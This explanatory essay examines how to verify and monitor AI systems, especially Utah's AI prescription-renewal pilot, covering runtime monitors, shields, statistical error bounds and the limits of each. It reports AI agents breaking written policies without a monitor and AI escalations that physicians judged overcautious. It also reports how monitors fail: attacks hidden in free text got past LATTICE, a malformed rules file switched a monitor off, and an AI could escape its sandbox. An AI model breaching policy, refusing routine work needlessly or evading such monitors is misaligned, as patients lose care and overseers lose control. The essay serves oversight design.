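An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). One set of tasks uses the 300-unit networks from the Reluplex work, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Checking them originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, in which three tools settled all 186 of these tasks, each within about two minutes.

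The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on that network. This exceeds the limit of a few thousand neurons given in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which recommends statistical testing instead of proof. But each proof shows only that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't change its label.

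Even small networks can be hard to verify. The competition also includes two small transformers, the type of network used in language models, with under 80,000 parameters each. On these, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties in the time allowed. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers had penalised it for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks. Nobody knows the right answers for these 200, and the tools don't yet have to supply proofs that others can check. A guarantee from such a tool therefore relies on the tool having no bugs.

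### Language models that interview patients

To verify Doctronic's chatbot in this way, someone would have to define X, the set of things patients might type, and U, the set of wrong replies. Neither has an agreed mathematical description.

Testing a language model on every possible text is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A checker can avoid trying them all if the inputs have a compact description, such as "all readings below 100", but nobody has one for all the ways to say "I feel faint when I stand up".

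Researchers therefore verify narrower properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It relies on a safety factor of 2 based on experiments, so the result is not fully a proof. A patient who rephrases a symptom changes the numbers representing the text in a different way, usually by much more.

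One task in the 2026 competition comes closer to medicine. It uses two small networks, one that sorts questions to a medical chatbot into two classes and one that detects people asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points, and the tools had to determine whether the network gives every point in the box the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases. The property held in 418 and failed in 662, even though the designers had trained the networks to pass. A failure doesn't prove that any real sentence is misclassified, since the box also contains points that no sentence produces. Some rewordings may also land outside the box, where a proof doesn't apply.

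Defining U is no easier. If U is "harmful advice", whether a reply is harmful depends on the patient's illness, their other drugs and what the patient does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that translations of rules into logic often have the wrong meaning. Better AI helps more with writing proofs than with stating the rules correctly. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs, and a proof checker will reject any incorrect proof they write, though it will accept a correct proof of the wrong rule.

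### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI in general. It calls for systems with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. In the insulin example, these are the equation for G′, the floor of 70, and the barrier certificate.

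"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, and its assumptions are hidden in the training data. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The Bergman model is probably in the middle, since experts can check its three equations but nobody has derived them from physics.

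Critics doubt that an adequate model of the world can be built. Nobody has a complete set of rules for biology, and even with one, nobody could measure a patient's starting state in enough detail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic argues that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

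Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof based on it holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly. If a pump reads glucose every five minutes and ε is 0.0001, the bound is 97 per cent for a day and 42 per cent for 30 days. A model can also allow a range of behaviour, as the insulin example does for meals, but wider ranges force the controller to be more cautious.

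Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against people would need to predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. That may be right about such an AI, but it doesn't apply to prescriptions, because a system can renew a drug that harms a patient without being able to predict anything about that patient.

The third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a proof are the easiest to defend. Clinical trials rely on the assumption that future patients will resemble those in the trial, which is often easier to believe than a set of equations for the body. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that highly capable AI without quantitative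 safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are, but the bounds for drugs come mainly from trials.

Developments up to 2026 have weakened the objection that proofs take too much work. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The objection about biology has weakened less, since even the step from three glucose variables to 13 remains unproved. The case for such proofs is therefore strongest where the rule depends little on physiology, as with the pain-relief pump.

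Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to monitor the world model while the system runs. The insulin pump could compare each reading with the range its model allows, and stop if a reading falls outside it. In the example with delayed insulin, the readings of 104 and 74.6 are within the range. The next should be at least 78.1, so the reading of 63.1 shows that the model is wrong, but by then the patient is already below the floor.

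## What can be enforced while a system is deciding?

The insulin pump that compared each reading with its model detected the error too late, because a reading describes something that has already happened. A prescription is easier to control. After an AI system proposes a renewal, a runtime monitor can check the order before the pharmacy receives it, but it can enforce only certain kinds of rule.

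### How a monitor works

Suppose a chatbot decides to renew a patient's antidepressant. A monitor would handle the order in four steps:

1. It intercepts the order before it leaves for the pharmacy.
2. It turns the order into a typed event, which is a record with fixed fields, such as renew(patient 812, sertraline, 50 mg, 90 days, 3 March).
3. It adds the event provisionally to the history of earlier prescriptions, renewals and consents, and checks whether the extended history obeys the specification.
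4. If it does, the monitor allows the order. If it doesn't, the monitor blocks the order, alters it to something permitted, or escalates the case to a clinician.

Some rules can only be checked against a history of earlier actions. A monitor without memory would approve three identical 90-day renewals on the same morning, since each seems acceptable on its own. The monitor that Kahani and colleagues built for privacy rules keeps two histories. It uses the first, which contains only the actions that went ahead, for later checks. The second, kept for auditors, also includes every action the monitor blocked.

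### Why the formulary rule holds

The rule is that every renewal sent at time t must be for a drug in F(t), the formulary in force at that time. Before the system sends anything, the history contains no breach. Now suppose the history contains no breach when the AI proposes another renewal. The monitor sends the order only if the drug is in F(t), so the history still contains no breach afterward. We can repeat this argument for any number of renewals.

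The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chose the drug, so it works equally well if the AI is careless, if a patient has manipulated it, or if the company replaces it with a newer model. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a test of this. Without a monitor, one AI model broke a written policy in 66.3 per cent of the changes it made, and another in 86.9 per cent. Enforcing the same rules on both brought their rates down to a similarly low level.

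The argument still assumes, as in the first section, that every order passes through the monitor (security engineers call this complete mediation), that the inputs are true, and that the monitor's code is correct. The AI must also be unable to alter that code.

Errors in that code can be easy to miss. *LATTICE* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through other software. Testing showed that the monitor skipped its rules if its rules file was malformed. The corrected version blocks the action instead, which engineers call failing closed.

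### Duties and deadlines

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a system's steps and stop the system, every rule it can enforce is a safety property, meaning a rule that something bad never happens.

Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the breach. The monitor observes one run of the system at a time, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs. For example, it can't enforce "The patient's race must not affect the decision", because that depends on what the system would have done for an otherwise identical patient. The monitor also can't observe the future. If the history so far breaks the rule, it must stop the system immediately, even if a later step would have repaired the breach, because that step might never come. Finally, it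 has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A monitor can't enforce a duty to treat or follow up if the duty has no deadline. For example, the rule that every patient who starts a drug eventually gets a follow-up call is a liveness property, so no log can show a breach. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but it can't make the seller provide the service. Similarly, a monitor could stop an AI system from accepting new patients until it has called the existing ones, but it couldn't make the system call.

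Adding a deadline, such as the 30-day limit for answering a request for records, turns the duty into a safety property. A monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the system. But it can enforce a deadline counted in the system's own steps. If the rule allows at most 20 other decisions while a request is waiting, the monitor can halt the system after the twentieth, which satisfies the rule even though the patient may never get an answer.

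One way around this is to make the duty a condition for another action. For example, the system could be allowed to send a prescription only after it has booked the follow-up. A monitor can enforce this rule because it concerns the order of actions. However, a patient may have to wait for the drug when no appointments are free, and a booked appointment may still not take place.

A monitor can't enforce the original duty without such a drawback if the action is irreversible. Ray (2026) proves this in *What Can Be Enforced?* for the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The monitor can't take back a payment it has let through if no confirmation comes, and blocking payments would also stop those that would have been confirmed. A monitor could instead alert a clinician before a deadline, but the guarantee would then assume that the clinician acts.

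Schneider's result also explains why a system that refers every patient to a physician breaks no prohibition. Restricting a system's behaviour further never makes it violate a safety property. A regulator who wants patients treated needs another measure, such as the share of routine requests the system completes.

Strict rules can make a system much less useful. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for AI agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written checks for 23 of the rules by hand and reported no unsafe actions, but that result covered only those 23. With the hand-written checks in place, agents doing ordinary tasks tried to change a record in 86 runs. The broader translated rules blocked 85 of them.

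Mondl and colleagues count these blocks as breaches of the rest of the policy, but they didn't measure how much useful work the agents could still do. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. An agent working through a benchmark probably has nobody to ask, so the figure may reflect how the rules were written as much as how the agents behaved. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

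### Shields

A shield is a monitor that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Doctronic's agreement allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, so if the AI proposed 120 days, a shield could send an order for 90 instead. As Ray points out, replacing actions doesn't enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce, but it can make the system more useful than blocking alone.

For prescriptions, there is often no suitable replacement. Swapping an unlisted drug for a listed one would change the treatment plan, which the agreement forbids, so the shield would have to escalate instead.

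Shields are more useful for learned controllers. Suppose a neural network chooses the dose for the one-variable insulin pump in the previous section. A shield sets the dose to zero whenever glucose is below 100, and otherwise limits it to one unit. The two-line proof that glucose never falls below 70 relied only on those two limits, so it holds for any network used with this shield, and nobody has to verify the network itself.

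But checking one step ahead isn't always enough. In the example with delayed insulin, the patient's reading was 104 while half of the first dose had yet to act. A shield that checks only the next reading would allow a second unit, because that reading would be 74.6. The reading after that would then be 63.1, even with no more insulin. The shield has to block the second unit at 104, which gives readings of 89.6 and 91.6. In general, it must keep the patient in states where a safe action is still available, and it needs a model of the patient to identify those states. The guarantee then relies on that model, as a proof before use does.

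### Compliance by construction

Another approach is to design the system so that forbidden steps are never available. Rombach and colleagues call this compliance by construction. A process model, a formal map of the permitted steps and their order, determines what the AI can do next.

In one example from drug manufacturing, the AI has to rate the severity of a fault. It reads the reports and must answer "minor", "major" or "critical". Before moving to the next step, the software checks that the answer is one of the three and that a critical rating triggers a notice to the regulator. The AI never chooses which step comes next, so it can't skip an approval. A prescribing system could work the same way if the step "send to pharmacy" became available only after the database check and the medical history were complete.

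The AI could still rate a critical fault as minor even if it performed every step in the right order. The proposal is also a research agenda, and Rombach and colleagues say its feasibility remains to be demonstrated.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. The agent first writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions. A verification program then checks that each action's preconditions hold, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, the program rejects a plan to cancel an airline booking because the plan doesn't include checking whether the passenger has already taken any of the flights. The agent may depart from even a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each action. If the monitor blocks one, the agent can use the plan to find another way to finish.

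Checking the plan helps with duties because it can show that every path to the plan's end includes a follow-up call. A monitor that watches single steps can't show this in advance. However, the AI could still stop partway through the plan, before it makes the call.

On 207 tasks with four AI models, no action broke the formalised rules. The monitor ensures this by design, so the more informative result is the success rate, which averaged 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) similarly reports that blocking a bad action can save a task the action would have ruined. Safety and usefulness therefore don't always conflict, at least when the rules are right. He and colleagues still had people check the translated rules by hand.

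### When the facts come from free text

The formulary check needs only a drug's name and a list. Kahani and colleagues tested a monitor, C-Trace, on rules whose inputs are harder to obtain. It enforces four principles from the European Union's data protection law:

- Consent: the system may use personal data for a purpose that needs consent only after the person has consented to that purpose.
- Purpose limitation: the company must have declared every purpose in advance.
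- Data minimisation: an action may use only the categories of data that its purposes require.
- Erasure: after a person asks for deletion, the system may not disclose that person's identity again.

All four are safety properties as written. For the first, the monitor accepts only consent that the application itself has recorded, so a user's claim alone doesn't satisfy the rule.

Kahani and colleagues ran four case studies: a shop, an airline, a bank and MedAgent, a healthcare assistant that works with patient records for treatment, research and billing. Each ran on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, which they set to carry out requests without refusing. They then tried to provoke breaches in 100 dialogues for each principle. Without a monitor, MedAgent breached consent in 50 dialogues, purpose limitation in 73, data minimisation in 85 and erasure in 40.

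When C-Trace had perfect information about the data in each event, it let no breaches through in any of the case studies and blocked no ordinary requests. In real use, another program, the extractor, has to recognise categories such as "health" or "date of birth" in free text. Kahani and colleagues simulated the extractor's mistakes by hiding categories from C-Trace at random. The table gives the share of MedAgent's breaches that C-Trace then missed.

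| Categories hidden | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% | 0% | 34% | 48% |

Across the four case studies, hiding 10 per cent of categories led the monitor to miss at most 12 per cent of breaches of any principle. When the extractor instead reported categories that weren't there, at the same rate, the monitor blocked up to 16 per cent of ordinary requests.

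The columns differ partly because some breaches involve more categories than others. If a breach involves one category, the monitor misses the breach whenever the extractor misses that category. If an action uses two unnecessary categories, the monitor misses the breach only when the extractor misses both, which happens 1 per cent of the time if it misses each independently with probability 10 per cent. The zeros for purpose limitation don't show that the rule is robust, because the experiment never hid the purposes.

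The monitor's logic was the same in every row of the table. To check that logic, Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in two other languages, and the versions agreed on every log they compared. All the missed breaches in the table came from errors in translating text into events. If the extractor reads a case correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, the monitor lets a breach through with probability at most ε, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

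A cleverer monitor can't fully make up for poor information. Ray shows that, for a single decision based on given information, there is a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed breaches. Better information can lower that minimum. *NOMOS* describes a monitor that takes its facts from the results of other software, such as database look-ups, rather than from the AI's account of them. A prescribing system can get the latest dose this way, but not signs of suicidality, which Legion's system must escalate, if the only evidence is what the patient types.

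### A guarantee with its assumptions listed

Calboreanu's LATTICE shows what a fuller statement of such a guarantee looks like. One component plans actions, a separate one judges them against the rules, and a gate lets through only those with a recorded approval. The central guarantee is that no action can bypass the gate. This and three supporting guarantees, such as a complete record of every action, rely on five listed assumptions:

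- Nobody can find two different files with the same digital fingerprint.
- Nobody can forge the digital signatures on approvals and records.
- The component that judges actions always gives the same verdict on the same input.
- Nobody can alter or delete past entries in the log.
- The AI can't break out of the isolated environment in which it runs.

Calboreanu also works out what would happen if some of these failed. If someone could alter the log, auditors could no longer rely on it to trace every action. If the AI escaped its environment, all the guarantees could fail.

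The list still omits two limits that Calboreanu states separately. The guarantees assume correct code, and the system doesn't check free text for hidden attacks. The second limit matters because, in one set of tests, all 34 attacks hidden in free text got through, while none of the 142 attacks on structured fields did.

In another test, AI models from four companies produced 4,000 sequences of actions. LATTICE escalated or blocked every action, safe or unsafe, because the rules required confirmation of a safety check in a particular field and the models had written it as ordinary text. In a separate run of 10,000 constructed actions, it allowed 6,000, none of them unsafe. Neither test shows how LATTICE would perform in medicine, which Calboreanu says needs its own rules and validation.

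Calboreanu has not formally proved that nothing can bypass the gate, and leaves that proof to future work. The evidence so far comes from tests. The system blocked all 21 attacks in one suite, but with so few attempts, the true bypass rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound).

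## What do trials and review periods prove about error rates?

The calculation behind LATTICE's upper bound of 13.3 per cent is short, and it applies equally well when physicians check an AI system's renewals.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose reviewers check n decisions, and each decision is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5 per cent:

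> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

LATTICE blocked all 21 attacks. If its true failure rate were above 13.3 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in 300 decisions, the bound on its error rate is therefore about 1 per cent.

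If the reviewers find k errors, the calculation uses the probability of finding k or fewer:

> Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n decisions are wrong. A computer can solve the equation for p, and statisticians call the answer the exact binomial bound. The bound falls below the true error rate only when the reviewers happen to see unusually few errors, which by construction happens at most 5 per cent of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that one particular system's error rate is below its bound.

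### Legion's thresholds

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to agree with a physician in more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests. Over the next 1,000, which physicians review only afterwards, agreement must exceed 99 per cent.

Five disagreements in 250 would be exactly 98 per cent agreement, so Legion can have at most four. By the same reasoning, it can have at most nine in the next 1,000. The table gives the bounds for these results and for some clean records.

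| Cases reviewed | Disagreements | Observed rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

Legion could pass the first stage with a true disagreement rate of 3.6 per cent, although passing seems to show that the rate is below 2 per cent. A system with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass about 13 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass 44 per cent of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 1 per cent would fail by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

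To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent, the state could allow at most one disagreement in the first 250 cases. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, it could allow at most four in 1,000 cases. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 cases with no disagreements, or about 4,740 with one.

### Doctronic's early results

Utah set no such figures for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement that lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no minimum. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials told the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but gave no number.

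In May 2026 Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent. They considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

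Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that a second physician looked at the disputed renewals. In 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. Neither article gives the number of cases, which is needed to calculate a confidence bound. Three disagreements in 100 cases would give an upper bound of 7.6 per cent, while 30 in 1,000 would give about 4 per cent.

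The figure of 97 per cent is also biased upward. The second physician saw only cases to which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The rise from 91 to 97 per cent means that second physicians sided with the AI in about six of every nine disputes, or 6 per cent of all cases. If the two physicians are interchangeable and don't see each other's answers, the first should approve and the second object in another 6 per cent. Both would then approve 85 per cent of the AI's recommendations, exactly one would approve 12 per cent, and neither would approve 3 per cent.

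On those assumptions, the physicians would agree with each other 88 per cent of the time. That fits the State of Utah's report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. It also suggests that Legion's threshold of 98 per cent agreement may be very hard to meet if a single physician judges each case, though Legion's drugs and questions are different.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. This rate of less than 26 per cent is far below the 72 per cent in the state's results, but the two percentages may have different denominators, since a request can end at the identity check before the AI recommends anything.

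Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed had safety concerns and led both physicians to disagree with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate of such cases was above 2 per cent, with an upper bound of at least 3.4 per cent. The state has also begun an independent evaluation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it, not an official auditor.

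Most of these disagreements may not have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none in the pilot's first three months ranked above "minor-to-moderate" on a published scale of medical risk. But Doctronic did the rating itself, and it rated only cases in which someone had disagreed.

### Patients, requests and groups of drugs

Accounts of the pilot differ on how the first 250 reviews are counted. The agreement signed by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers to the first 250 patients across all medicines, and then to the next 1,000 patients. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines.

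The original rule was per patient. Each group of medicines must now qualify for the second phase separately, so the count by group better describes the current pilot.

The change greatly affects the upper bound on the error rate. Spread over about 190 medicines, 250 patients average little more than one per medicine. If blood thinners made up 4 per cent of requests, physicians would see ten of them, and ten error-free cases would leave an upper bound of 26 per cent. With 250 error-free cases for blood thinners alone, the bound is 1.2 per cent.

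Testing each group separately also gives a bad system more chances to pass. Suppose ten groups each had a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent and faced Legion's first threshold. Each would have a 13 per cent chance of passing, so if the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 75 per cent. A regulator can compensate by requiring higher confidence for each group.

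Errors on requests from the same patient may not be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system misinterprets a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on all three. In the extreme case, 250 requests from 125 patients provide only as much information as 125 independent requests, and the upper bound on the error rate when no errors are found doubles to 2.4 per cent.

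The amount of review in the later phases is uncertain. The signed agreement requires physicians to check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in the second phase. If reviewers find no errors, checking 100 cases instead of 1,000 raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.3 to about 3 per cent.

In the third phase, the agreement requires a monthly review of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals. If renewals continue at the pace of the first nine months, there will be fewer than seven reviews a month, and reaching 2,995 reviews would take more than 37 years. Volume should rise if the system becomes autonomous, but the early samples will be too small to reveal much about rare errors.

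### Agreement and correctness

All these bounds are on how often the AI disagrees with a physician. The rate of wrong decisions can be higher, because the AI and the physician can make the same mistake.

The AI and the physician reviewing its work are especially likely to make the same mistake when they lack the same information. The physicians in Doctronic's pilot judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists in its May memorandum what a record of dispensed drugs can leave out, including kidney tests, a recent pregnancy and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. That diagnosis matters for a patient on a common antidepressant, but if the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend renewal and the physician may approve it, and the case counts as agreement.

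The memorandum argues that the formulary reduces this risk by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the formulary includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and Nonalgorithmic points out that using it safely requires blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes laboratory requirements for several other drugs on the list.

A simple inequality shows how much this could matter. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, and c the share of wrong decisions that the physician rejects. The disagreement rate d is then at least c × e, so:

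> e ≤ d ÷ c

If physicians catch every error, the bound on disagreement is also a bound on error. If they catch half, Legion's 3.6 per cent bound on disagreement becomes a 7.2 per cent bound on error. Reviewers can't work out the share of errors physicians catch from agreement data, but they could estimate it by planting known errors among the cases or by ordering blood tests for a random sample of patients. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, would lower that share if physicians see the AI's recommendation before they decide.

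Some disagreements aren't errors by the AI. The first physician may have been too cautious, and in most of Doctronic's disputes the second physician apparently thought so.

A useless system can also have a high agreement rate. If physicians refused 1 per cent of the requests that reach Legion, a program that approved every request would agree with them 99 per cent of the time and would have about an 89 per cent chance of passing the first threshold.

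The result also depends on what the reviewers compare. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which did not measure performance on renewals. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent, so the two often chose compatible treatments while disagreeing about the diagnosis. The study also found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical content), but by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to 0.6 per cent.

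### An earlier trial with an independent standard

The US Food and Drug Administration had already faced some of these problems with IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's review. The agency authorised it in 2018, after a trial by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics and analysed 819. The researchers checked the system's results against an independent reading centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes, rather than asking whether a doctor agreed with the system. They also set separate targets in advance for the two kinds of error. The system had to detect at least 85 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others.

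The system detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease, or 87 per cent, and cleared 556 of 621 without it, or about 90 per cent. Both rates beat their targets. But with 25 misses in 198, the exact binomial bound means the true miss rate could be as high as about 17 per cent, above the 15 per cent that the target implies. For false alarms the bound is about 13 per cent, below the permitted 17.5 per cent.

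The trial analysed 819 people, but only the 198 with the disease provided evidence about missed cases. The problem is probably worse for prescription renewals. If two in every 100 requests were dangerous to renew, 250 requests would contain about five dangerous ones, and a system that caught all five could still miss up to 45 per cent of dangerous requests.

### Who sets the acceptable rate?

Legion's thresholds combine the decision about how many errors are acceptable with the decision about how much evidence is enough. Levy and Perl propose a certificate that separates them. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which it must hold. A test then computes an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

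Applied to Legion's first threshold, this rule would allow one disagreement in 250 instead of four. The 2 per cent limit would stay the same, because statistics can't determine what rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates for the sake of mobility. They want public deliberation before an authority sets the figure, and they report that no major jurisdiction has done this for high-risk AI.

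For renewals, the choice depends on how bad a wrong renewal is compared with a needless delay. Suppose a wrong renewal does harm h, and making a patient wait for a suitable drug does harm m. If a fraction p of the AI's renewals are wrong, sending them all does harm p × h per request. Holding them all for a physician who makes no mistakes does harm (1 − p) × m. The two are equal when:

> p = m ÷ (m + h)

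At p = 2 per cent, h is 49 times m, so an authority that accepts this rate is in effect treating a wrong renewal as about 49 times as bad as a delay. That might be reasonable for an allergy tablet but looks far too lenient for a blood thinner. Engineers have no special right to choose this ratio, and a company that earns money from each renewal has a financial interest in the choice.

### RoMA and gRoMA

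For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a method that Levy developed with other researchers. It estimates how often small random changes to an input make a neural network give a wrong answer, and it needs no access to the network's internals. It works as follows:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, and make many randomly altered copies within a fixed limit.
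2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that the score crosses the level that counts as a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs in one category, such as photographs of pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With n inputs and confidence 1 − δ, the margin is:

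> t = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

For 250 inputs at 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the error rate that is 7.7 percentage points above the observed rate. If none of the 250 cases contains an error, the exact binomial bound is only 1.2 per cent, so Hoeffding's inequality can be very conservative.

Researchers have checked RoMA against exact counts on the 300-unit aircraft networks from the Reluplex work. Its estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, whereas exact counting took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate when failure rates are a few per cent, but much weaker evidence when they are very low, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be far larger than the rate itself.

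The normality assumption causes the same difficulty. Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 triggers a serious failure that the other copies' scores don't predict. A test with 1,000 copies would miss that failure about 90 per cent of the time. The scores it did record could fit a bell curve perfectly and imply a failure rate of one in a billion, even though the true rate was at least one in 10,000.

Language models often violate the normality assumption. When the researchers changed single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently failed the normality test even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close in two cases where the researchers could count every possibility. It estimated that 94.44 and 93.94 per cent of changes were harmless, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84 per cent. The second estimate was slightly too high, and without normality the formal guarantee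 doesn't apply to either.

Levy and Perl suggest two remedies. One is exhaustive counting, which is feasible only for small sets of inputs. The other is to limit the certificate to changes for which the scores are normal, such as replacing words with synonyms. But the narrower certificate might not cover typing errors, which patients will still make.

A more basic limitation for healthcare is that gRoMA doesn't count answers that were wrong from the start. It begins with inputs that the network already classifies correctly and measures how easily a right answer turns into a wrong one. For Doctronic's chatbot, it could help show that rewording "I feel faint" rarely changes the decision, but it couldn't show that the decision was medically right.

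### Aviation's one in a billion

In aviation, a function as critical as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl use this target in a worked example about a car's emergency braking, which describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. They note that Hoeffding's inequality can be used to calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the sample would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to test at a million a second.

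The exact binomial bound requires fewer decisions, but still too many for medicine. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion decisions without an error. A service that handled a million renewals a day would need more than eight years to reach that number, and physicians would have to check every renewal.

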